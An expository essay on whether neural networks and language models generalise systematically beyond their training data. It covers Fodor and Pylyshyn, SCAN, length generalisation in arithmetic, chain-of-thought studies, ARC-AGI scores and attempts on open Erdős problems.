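In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain how people think. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. By contrast, someone who has learned a language from a phrase book may know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

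Their explanation is that sentences and thoughts consist of parts, and that each part means roughly the same thing wherever it appears. A network could instead use separate units for "John as the lover" and "John as the loved one", no more closely related than any other two units. It could then learn to represent one thought without being able to represent the other. Since people are never like this, Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the mind is not a network at the level of thoughts.

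They accept that a network could carry out the operations of a system that manipulates symbols, much as a computer's circuits do. They argue that nothing about networks as such makes them systematic. Their argument therefore allows for a systematic network and leaves open whether training can produce one.

### Copying even numbers

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, tested this by training networks to take a five-digit binary number and return it unchanged. The training examples were the 15 even numbers from 00010 to 11110, all of which end in 0. The test input was 11111. When Marcus informally asked adults, they consistently answered 11111, but the networks gave 0 for the last digit.

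We can see why in a network that has one output unit per digit and no layers in between. The last output unit computes

$$o_5=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i x_i\Big),$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th digit of the input and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With the usual loss for such a task, each training example changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_i=\eta\,(t-o_5)\,x_i,$$

where $t$ is the correct last digit and $\eta$ is the step size. Because $t$ is always 0, training only ever pushes the unit's output down. The weight $w_5$, which connects the unit to the last input digit, never changes at all, because $x_5$ is always 0. Suppose that training ends with $b=-3$, with the first four weights at −1, and with $w_5$ still at its random starting value of 0.1. For 11111 the sum is −6.9, and the output is about 0.001.

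The other four output units have learned to copy, but the last one has its own weights, so their training does not help it. Adding a layer of hidden units does not solve the problem, because the last unit's own connections have still been trained only to produce 0.

Marcus distinguishes this failure from ordinary recombination. He treats each input as a list of features and says that it lies within the training space if every one of its feature values has occurred in training. For a network trained on 101 and 011, 111 is a new combination but lies within the training space. In the case that failed, 11111 lay outside the training space because every training number ended in 0. An earlier network by Hinton had already managed some recombination. After learning 100 of the 104 facts in two family trees, it correctly answered three of the remaining four in one run and all four in another. A new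 family member would have needed a new input unit, and therefore a value from outside the training space.

The even numbers also fit the rule "copy the first four digits and write 0", so the network's answer is logically consistent with them. Marcus concedes that no single answer is correct, but he objects that networks tend to learn a different rule from people, which makes them poor models of human learning.

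The network generalises differently if all five output units share the same weights, so that each computes $\sigma(b+w x_i)$ from its own digit. Training on the first four digits might give $b=-5$ and $w=10$, and the last unit would then turn a 1 into 0.993. This network copies odd numbers without training on any, because its designer assumed that every position follows the same rule. Marcus suggests that a network might avoid the limitation if its architecture implemented operations on symbols, and shared weights can be seen as a small step in that direction.

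### Commands for an imaginary robot

Lake and Baroni (2018) built a larger test called SCAN, in which a network translates simple commands into sequences of actions. For example, "jump twice after walk left" becomes "turn left, walk, jump, jump". The test's commands, about 20,000 in total, are all made from a few verbs, directions and words such as "twice" and "and". Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, and split the commands into training and test sets in several ways. The table shows the best accuracy they found for each split.

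| Test commands | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Longer commands with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| Longer commands with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

In the last two tests, the networks also trained on the commands that did not contain the held-out phrase. They had therefore learned what "walk twice" and "run twice" mean, but could not work out "jump twice". The result for "turn left" suggests that they failed because jumping occurred only by itself in training, so they had no practice at producing it within a sequence. Turning left was part of many other training sequences, since "walk left" and "run left" both begin with it.

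These were small networks trained from scratch, but larger networks have long shown the same two weaknesses. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, notes that performance can still drop substantially when known words appear in new contexts or in sentences longer than those seen in training. Conklin adds that models struggle even when trained on more data than a person hears in 200 lifetimes, though the studies cited for this are from 2020 and 2021.

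### Practising on many small languages

Five years after introducing SCAN, Lake and Baroni (2023) reported a way to train for the missing skill. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, they trained a standard transformer on a stream of different compositional tasks, a method they call meta-learning for compositionality.

Each task uses a small made-up language with its own grammar. The input contains a few study examples followed by a new instruction. If the examples show that "dax" means a red circle, "wif" means a green circle and "dax fep" means three red circles, the network should answer "wif fep" with three green circles. In the next task, "dax" may mean a blue circle and "fep" may do something else, so memorising what the words mean doesn't help. The network can reuse only the skill of working out each word's meaning from the examples and combining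 those meanings.

People who saw 14 study examples in one such language answered correctly about 81% of the time. The transformer was correct about 82% of the time, and many of its errors resembled theirs. Lake and Baroni had included some human-like mistakes in its training, which makes the resemblance less striking. On SCAN, a network trained with the same method got fewer than 1% of commands wrong in the tests with new uses of known words, but it got every command wrong in the test with longer action sequences. On another dataset, it also failed completely on sentences with more deeply nested structures than those in training.

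*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* presents its results as a successful answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. The results do show that a standard network can become systematic, but it does so through training on tasks that reward systematicity, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a theory under which a mind would almost have to be systematic.

Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) raise a different objection in *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, arguing that the network may have learned only the distribution of tasks that the researchers' program could generate, which requires no compositional ability. They are right that a new grammar from the same program is an in-distribution task, even if its sentences look new. The failure on longer sequences fits this account. But the network may still have compositional ability within the range it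 practised, since it could not have memorised the answers for a grammar it had never seen.

*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar success with pictures of coloured animals. After meta-learning, a network performed well on combinations of colour and animal missing from its study examples. Like people, it did better when similar examples were grouped in blocks than when they were mixed.

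### Adding longer numbers

Addition is a good test of length generalisation because the procedure taught at school, adding digits column by column and carrying the one, works for numbers of any length. A transformer trained on numbers of up to 20 digits can add other numbers in that range almost perfectly and yet fail on numbers a few digits longer.

Much of the problem comes from how a transformer represents position. Attention by itself takes no account of order, so developers add a signal to each item that indicates its place in the input. If this signal is a separate list of learned numbers for each place, and no training input reached place 60, training has never adjusted the numbers for place 60. Marcus's last output unit had the same problem.

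Signals based on the distance between two items do not solve this. When we write two $n$-digit numbers with a plus sign between them, digits with the same place value are $n+1$ places apart. This distance is 21 for 20-digit numbers and 101 for 100-digit numbers, so a network that has learned to look back at most 21 places will not find the matching digit in the 100-digit case.

The remedy is to give digits of equal place value the same position label. Both units digits get one label, both tens digits get the next, and so on. The rule "add the digits with matching labels, plus any carry" is then the same for every length. Writing the answer from the units upwards also helps, because each carry is then available before the digit that depends on it. Training still has to include the higher labels, so McLeish and colleagues (2024) start the labels at a random number. A 20-digit number might use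 labels 57 to 76, for example.

With this scheme, transformers trained on numbers of up to 20 digits were up to 99% accurate on 100-digit numbers. Cho and colleagues (2024) used a similar scheme with a one-layer transformer. After training on numbers of up to 30 digits, it was right more than 95% of the time on numbers of up to 200 digits.

Success can also depend on chance. Yongchao Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 40 digits, with extra symbols marking the matching digits. The best networks were more than 98% accurate on 100-digit sums. Others that differed only in their random seeds did much worse, though all had learned the shorter sums. This is another case of underspecification.

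Hattie Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed a general rule for which tasks allow length generalisation. They wrote programs in a simple language whose operations a transformer can easily perform. They conjectured that a transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs if a short program in this language solves the task at every length, and if the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fails on longer inputs.

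Copying a list illustrates the idea. If no item occurs twice, a short program can copy the list by finding the item it has just written in the original and writing the one that follows. For the list c, a, f, b, it writes f after a. The program fails on the list a, b, a, c because a is followed by both b and c. In their experiments, transformers learned to copy lists much longer than those in training when the items were all different, but not when items repeated.

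This work is a conjecture with experimental support, although Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) describe it as a proof in *Beyond the Training Distribution*. What counts as a short program also depends on the language chosen. The conjecture does explain why the labels help with addition, since a program can match labels instead of calculating which digits belong together.

### Variety instead of quantity

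The results so far suggest that recombination depends on two conditions. Each part should appear in enough different combinations during training that learning the parts is easier than memorising the combinations. The network should also apply what it learns about a part wherever that part occurs, because either its design or its training encourages this. The "jump" example does not meet the first condition, and Marcus's output unit meets neither.

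del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025), in *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, tested the first condition directly. They trained a transformer on pictures of scenes with between 3 and 10 objects. Each picture came with a text description in which some words were hidden, and the network had to fill in the missing words. The objects were spheres, cubes and cylinders. In training, some colours never appeared on cubes and others never appeared on cylinders, and the test scenes contained these missing combinations.

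With eight colours, the network named the shape almost perfectly on familiar combinations of colour and shape but got it wrong on almost all new ones. Random guessing among the three shapes would have been right a third of the time, so the network must have been inferring shape from colour. Adding more training scenes with the same eight colours slightly reduced its accuracy on new combinations.

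When del Río and colleagues increased the number of colours from 8 to 216, accuracy on new combinations rose by 86 or 89 percentage points (the paper gives both figures). A network trained with 216 colours on a quarter as many scenes still did far better than the eight-colour network trained on the full set.

If each colour goes with only one of the two shapes, colour predicts shape as reliably with 216 colours as with eight. But the shortcut now needs a table of 216 entries, while the shape itself is no harder to see. Variety may therefore work by making the shortcut more complicated than the intended rule, which fits the earlier evidence that networks tend to learn simple features.

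Two other changes weakened the link between colour and shape. Limiting each picture to three colours raised shape accuracy by up to 14.8 points but lowered colour accuracy by up to 14.3. Randomly changing the hue of whole pictures raised shape accuracy by up to 15 points.

### Objects seen from new angles

Variety helps only with some kinds of new view. In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (2021; journal version 2025), Cooper, Harari and colleagues trained networks to tell apart 50 objects of one kind, such as 50 aeroplanes. The networks saw some aeroplanes from every angle and the rest from only a narrow range of angles. They then had to recognise aeroplanes from the second group at angles they had seen only for other aeroplanes.

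Accuracy on these tests rose as the number of aeroplanes seen from every angle increased from 10 to 40, although the total number of training pictures stayed at 200,000. The networks had learned something about rotation from some aeroplanes and applied it to others. What they learned also carried over between aeroplanes and abstract shapes made of blocks.

Most of the improvement was for rotations within the plane of the picture, like turning a photograph on a table. These rotations only move the visible features around, but turning an aeroplane to show its underside reveals details that were in no training picture of that aeroplane and that the network cannot learn from other aeroplanes. Networks did recognise some of these views if the view was close to a familiar one or had a similar outline, as the front and back of an aeroplane do. Cooper and colleagues used these few kinds of similarity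 to predict how accurate the networks would be at different angles, and the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was above 0.8 in all their experiments.

### Right answers from the wrong parts

A high score on new combinations does not prove that a network has learned the parts we have in mind. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis demonstrated this with small coloured grids modelled on the ARC competition's puzzles. Each grid shows one object, and the network must redraw the grid with the object moved five pixels. Shape, colour and direction of movement each have two possible values, which gives eight combinations.

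Training covered only four of the eight combinations of colour, shape and direction. If one of them is a red square that moves up, the other three each change one attribute, for example to a blue square that moves up. Blue objects therefore appear in only one training combination, so "blue" is in much the same position as "jump" in SCAN. A test at distance 1 changes two attributes, such as a blue square that moves in the other direction, and the test at distance 2 changes all three.

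Ordinary networks did badly, as the first condition would predict. At distance 1, a transformer drew 40% of the grids correctly, and two older kinds of network drew at most 10%. None of the three drew any correctly at distance 2. When one of the older kinds, a convolutional network, made an error, it usually drew the correct object but moved it in the direction it had learned for objects of that kind.

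Dimitriadis and Samothrakis also built a network that copies pixels from the input to the output and tends to copy whole rows and columns together. It reached 100% at both distances. But when the task was to rotate the object instead of move it, this network failed at distance 2, like all the others, and solved only some of the grids at distance 1. Because the network works by copying, the researchers could trace where each output pixel came from. They found that the network was shuffling rows and columns and had not learned to treat the object as a unit.

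They conclude that even a perfect OOD score can come from features that are useless for other tasks, and that researchers should look inside a network as well as at its score. Looking inside is sound advice, but whether a feature is "wrong" depends on the task. Copying rows and columns is a good way to shift an object on a plain background, and is wrong only if we want the same network to rotate objects too. Testing the network on both tasks is a simpler check, and would have exposed the limitation without any inspection. They also tested only five networks, none of them large, and did not try actions made up of several steps.

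### Distance from the training examples

Networks that succeed on new combinations may do so mainly when those combinations resemble the training examples. Voigt and colleagues measured this for program synthesis, the task of writing a program that produces given outputs from given inputs. They listed about seven million arithmetic programs, each built from up to six operations such as addition, sine and square root. A transformer saw 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and had to write a program that reproduced all of them.

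Because they knew every training program, they could measure how far each test program was from the training set. They measured distance in two ways, one comparing what the programs do, by the shape of their graphs, and the other comparing how the programs are written. For each measure, they trained networks on programs from the central 80% of the space and tested them on programs from both that region and the outer 20%.

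| Kind of novelty | Solved within the training region | Solved outside it |
|---|---|---|
| New behaviour | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| New structure | 18.8% | 13.0% |

These success rates are for a single attempt. The networks did as well on unfamiliar graphs as on familiar ones, but their success rate fell by almost a third when the program needed an unfamiliar structure. Larger networks did better throughout but did not close this gap, and each equal improvement required multiplying the computation. Programs with unfamiliar structures may also be harder for any network, and the comparison did not include a network trained on them.

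Varied training data again made a network less sensitive to distribution shift. A network trained on programs that varied in both behaviour and structure solved about 19% of each of three differently sampled test sets. Another network, trained on programs chosen to cover as many behaviours as possible, solved 30.5% of the test set sampled in the same way as its training data, but only about 10% of the other two.

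When the test programs came from a different distribution, those the networks solved were, on average, closer to a training program than those they failed. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) reports a related pattern in ARC puzzles, where a network often solved the test puzzles closest to its training puzzles. Voigt and colleagues infer that their networks use a kind of fuzzy retrieval, filling in between known programs instead of building new ones from first principles. The evidence is only a correlation, and a network that did build programs from parts might show the same pattern, because programs with unusual structures may also take more steps to work out.

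A system that has the right parts may still fail to find the right order for them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (2025) describes a puzzle whose solution is to recolour some pixels and then shift them to the right. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes changes to a program and an automatic test selects the better versions, found the recolouring immediately but never found the shift, however long it kept revising the program. With ten possible operations, there are 100 programs of two steps and 10,000 of four, so the system needs some guide to which combinations to try.

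Voigt and colleagues suggest that large language models may score highly on programming tests because a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen something close to almost any test question. Their own networks also succeeded near the training data, but these had at most eight layers and wrote each program without intermediate reasoning, so the experiments cannot confirm the explanation for large language models.

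## Do language models solve problems unlike those they were trained on?

Language models can now solve some problems that nobody had solved before, and the best ones learn the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person. Yet models have often failed on slightly altered versions of questions they usually answer correctly. Both findings are hard to interpret because outsiders don't have the training data, so they cannot measure how far a question is from the nearest training example. Voigt and colleagues were able to measure this distance for their small programs.

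Researchers have three ways to test a language model on new kinds of problems without seeing its training data. They can alter a familiar task so that a remembered answer is wrong, write a new kind of task and keep it secret, or use a problem that nobody has solved. Other researchers train small models on data they have made themselves.

### Altering a familiar task

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models familiar tasks with one rule changed. One task was to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where we carry at nine instead of ten. In base 10, 58 + 26 is 84. In base 9, 8 + 6 makes one nine plus five, so we write 5, carry 1 and get 85. A model that has learned the general procedure only needs to change the number at which it carries. GPT-4 was nearly always right in base 10 but much less accurate in base 9. It tended to do better in bases 8 and 16, which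 programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Since the models usually did better than chance, Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures tied to the common version of a task.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) asked language models to decode a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They kept the rule the same and varied how likely the answer was as a sequence of words. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was likely and 13% of the time when it was unlikely, although the decoding is equally simple in both cases.

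A language model learns how probable each piece of text is, and these probabilities can override weak evidence from the cipher. Suppose a model's decoding favours the right word over a similar one by 4 to 1, but the similar word is ten times as common in that position. The combined odds are then 10 to 4 in favour of the wrong word. If the model decodes letter by letter and its evidence favours the right word by 1,000 to 1, the right word wins by 100 to 1. This would explain why reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, do better. When McCoy and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's early reasoning model, its accuracy ranged from 47% on the least likely answers to 92% on the most likely. Reasoning models should also do much better at sums in base 9, perhaps while still favouring base 10 to a similar degree, but this is an inference from the cipher results.

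*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Most models lost some accuracy, and more when the numbers changed than when the names did, but GPT-4o lost less than a percentage point. Adding an irrelevant remark had a much larger effect. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but several models subtracted the five small ones. GPT-4o lost about 32 percentage points on questions with such remarks, and o1-preview lost about 17.

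Later reasoning models had similar trouble. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan and colleagues (2025) changed a phrase in well-known elementary problems so that the usual solution no longer applied, and found that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 could lose around 60% of their performance. An example in Mynavi News, from a textbook by François Chollet and Matthew Watson, shows how this can happen. For some months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilograms of steel and one kilogram of feathers weigh the same. The web contains many copies of the trick question in which both weigh one kilogram.

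These tests show that familiarity affects accuracy, but they can exaggerate the effect because an altered task may also be harder. People are slower in base 9 too, and a pupil might reasonably assume that a teacher mentioned the small kiwis for a reason. The stronger models still scored far above zero on the altered questions, whereas a model that had only memorised answers would score close to zero.

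### Small models with known training data

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested when chain of thought, the practice of writing out intermediate steps, works on new problems. They trained language models from scratch on an artificial task, so they knew what the training data contained. Each problem gives the model a short string of letters and two operations to apply in turn. "Rotate" moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and "shift" moves the first letter to the end. For example, rotating CAKE gives PNXR, and shifting that gives NXRP.

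The models were perfect on combinations of operations from their training. The table shows what happened with new ones.

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Steps correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
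| Shift–rotate | Rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

In the last two rows, the models wrote out the steps in the order used in their training. Their answers were right only because the order of these two operations does not affect the result. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model followed the requested steps. In the first two rows, the models wrote correct steps but gave wrong answers.

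Changes in length and format also caused failures. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Models trained on problems with one number of steps failed on problems with a different number. Inserting a meaningless symbol into the question lowered accuracy, especially among the letters or the names of the operations. But the models quickly learned the missing combination when examples of it made up only about 0.015% of the data in further training.

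Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain of thought reproduces patterns from the training data and is "a brittle mirage" beyond them. They support this with a theorem that bounds the expected loss on the test distribution by the training loss, plus a term for the limited sample, plus $2B\Delta$. Here $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which ranges from 0 to 1. Like the classical bounds for distribution shift, this is only an upper limit, so it does not imply that models must fail on new problems. If every test problem is of a kind absent from training, $\Delta$ is 1 and the limit exceeds $B$, so it gives no information about the loss.

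These results are arguably weak evidence about large models. Most of the models tested had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and they had learned only this task. In some tests, the training data never showed what "shift" means, so a person with the same data could not have answered either. The test on "shift–shift" is fairer, but its training data contained only three combinations. Del Río and colleagues found with coloured shapes that networks can fail on new combinations when the training data has little variety and do well when it has more.

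Zhao and colleagues partly answered the objection by fine-tuning two pretrained models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on their artificial task, and found similar trends. This suggests that large models also fail when they learn a task from narrow data. It does not show how narrow their pretraining data are for ordinary questions, which the researchers acknowledge they cannot measure for commercial models.

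### Chaining familiar steps

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, November 2026) presents a theory of how chain of thought could succeed on a problem that combines familiar steps in a new way. For example, a model that has learned to translate from English to French and from French to German can translate from English to German by doing one after the other. The model applies the same predictor at every step and writes down the result for the next one, so it doesn't have to learn the whole task at once.

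Liang and colleagues' main result is that the risk, or expected loss, on the final answer is at most a constant times the sum of the risks on the individual steps. The constant grows with the number of words or symbols the model writes per step, but not with the number of steps. The sum still grows as steps are added, and they prove that this cannot be avoided in general, since one mistake can make every later step wrong.

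Another part of the bound covers the error from learning each step from a limited number of examples. This part grows only with the square root of the number of steps, because one predictor learns from the examples for all the steps. A chain four times as long doubles it, provided that each step has as many examples as before. If the steps in training differ from those in the new problem, the bound gains a term for each step that measures the difference.

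Liang and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on chains of five operations such as reversing a string or removing repeated symbols. The table shows percentage accuracy on chains of different lengths.

| Chains in training | Steps written out | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
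| 3 steps | Yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| 3 and 5 steps | Yes | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| 3 steps | No | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| 3 and 5 steps | No | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

Writing out the steps made most of the difference. It also let the model use an operation in chains when that operation, like "jump" in SCAN, had appeared only by itself in training. In these cases, accuracy on nine-step chains was between 67% and 87%, depending on the operation.

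Accuracy fell more on longer chains than accumulated mistakes can explain. The model trained on single steps got 91.8% on three-step problems. If every step were equally reliable, it would have got $0.918^3$, or 77%, on nine-step problems, but it got 22.3%. Its individual steps must have become less reliable in longer problems, possibly because a long list of remaining operations was unfamiliar.

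This may also reconcile the two studies. At each step in Liang and colleagues' format, the model copies out the current string and the remaining operations, so the later stages of a long problem look like a short problem. When the researchers left out this record, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85.4% to 67.6%. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the new combination always stayed in the model's context, so the familiar step was surrounded by unfamiliar text. The theory covers models trained on worked examples, and Liang and colleagues exclude the reinforcement learning and search that developers of the strongest reasoning models use.

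### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A dispute in 2025 also concerned errors over many steps. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on puzzles whose size they could increase. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ discs takes $2^n-1$ moves, or 7 moves for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

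The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond some size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, although they could have written more. Giving them the correct algorithm barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a basic limit in the models' reasoning.

Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written with the AI model Claude Opus. The larger Hanoi puzzles needed so many moves that models reached their output limits, and some wrote that they were stopping for this reason. When asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, models could write one. Lawsen also found that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three had no solution, yet the test had counted every failure to solve them as a mistake.

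Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Models solved solvable river crossings with more than 100 pairs. They still failed at the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work in stages, so output limits were only part of the cause.

A small chance of error per move is enough to produce such a collapse. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time completes all 1,023 moves only 36% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues (2025) got around this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* by giving each move to a separate call of a language model, with only the information needed for that move, and having several calls vote on the move. The system solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes over a million moves.

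We can learn fairly little about novelty from this dispute, because the Tower of Hanoi is a famous puzzle and its rule is the same at every size. The length of the solution changed, so the collapse was a failure of length generalisation. It was a real weakness in a model working alone, but it isn't evidence that models cannot deal with unfamiliar rules.

### Puzzles written to be new

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns unfamiliar rules. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argues that skill alone is a poor measure because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. If two systems play a game equally well, but one learned in ten rounds and the other in ten million, Chollet would call the first more intelligent, provided it did not start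 with more relevant knowledge.

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 has a few pairs of small coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by dropping objects to the bottom. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the foundation that runs the tests, two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. At least two untrained members of the public solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2.

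Scores on ARC-AGI stayed low for years and then rose quickly. An early version of OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, or 87.5% with much more computation. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the best language models rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. ARC Prize reported that, between those dates, the best entry in a public competition solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle.

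ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with simple games without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does and what the goal is, and the score depends on how many actions this takes. People can solve every game. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two later models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

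In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard harness, used for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's harness, compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at the highest effort.

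Some of the earlier low scores must therefore have reflected lost memory as well as trouble with new games. OpenAI had made this argument about its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's official score as 7.8% and notes that the standard harness discarded its reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that a common set-up without provider-specific settings makes the comparison fair. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although they come from different harnesses. On the same harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for models released in the same year.

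### General ability or practice?

ARC Prize reports scores only on unpublished puzzles, to reduce the risk that a model has seen them. A model may still have trained on similar puzzles. ARC Prize tested a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained on 75% of the public training puzzles for ARC-AGI-1. In late 2025, ARC Prize reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the code. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material.

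A model doesn't need broad ability to score well on ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters that the company trained only on ARC data. The network solved about 76% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, with two attempts at each, but its skill did not carry over well to the harder puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, where it solved only about 17%. Cognizant reported the result itself and used public puzzles, so it is not directly comparable with the official scores.

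Astra's results are harder to attribute to practice alone. It had to discover the rules of each hidden game, and with the provider's harness it used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way. Its analysts found that Astra turned each game into a compact set of written rules, which it used to plan its moves.

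But the count of actions starts when the game does, whereas Chollet's definition also takes account of the experience a system brings to the game, and only OpenAI knows how many similar games Astra was trained on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model "saturates" the test. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The reason it gives is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

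These results do contradict the strongest version of Chollet's position. In the passages that Mynavi News quotes, he and Watson write that whether a language model can solve a problem depends entirely on how familiar the problem is, not on its complexity, and that it fails on even very simple problems if they are new. They compare such models to a database that interpolates between stored patterns, and argue that making the models larger will not remove the limitation. The book appeared before Astra. Astra works out hidden games in fewer moves than most people do, so it can solve at least some simple problems that are new in their details.

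A weaker version, in which familiarity improves accuracy, is consistent with the evidence from altered tasks. Chollet and Watson also propose combining pattern recognition with program-like reasoning, and Astra's written rules look like a step in that direction. ARC Prize saw Astra write its own maze solvers and planning programs when it could run code in a different harness.

### Problems nobody had solved

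Unsolved mathematical problems avoid the most direct form of contamination, because a model cannot have memorised a solution that does not exist. They are also far harder than puzzles. The problems usually come from Paul Erdős, a mathematician who posed many hundreds of them, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website.

People can easily be wrong about which problems are unsolved. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom, who had listed the problems as open, objected that the model had found published solutions he had not known about. The literature search was useful, but GPT-5 had not solved the problems itself.

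The research organisation Epoch AI built a more careful test with Bloom's help, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

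Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%), one with a counterexample and the other with a proof, while the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved 5 of the 68 at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It solved two of the five on every attempt but needed several attempts to solve the other three.

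The test may underestimate the models, because writing a proof in Lean is a large task in itself. An OpenAI model had earlier resolved another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a known result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The count includes solutions by anyone using any method, so it is not comparable with the 3%. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about its attempts for outsiders to work out a success rate. Future models may have these solutions in their training data, so Epoch plans to leave such problems out when it compares models.

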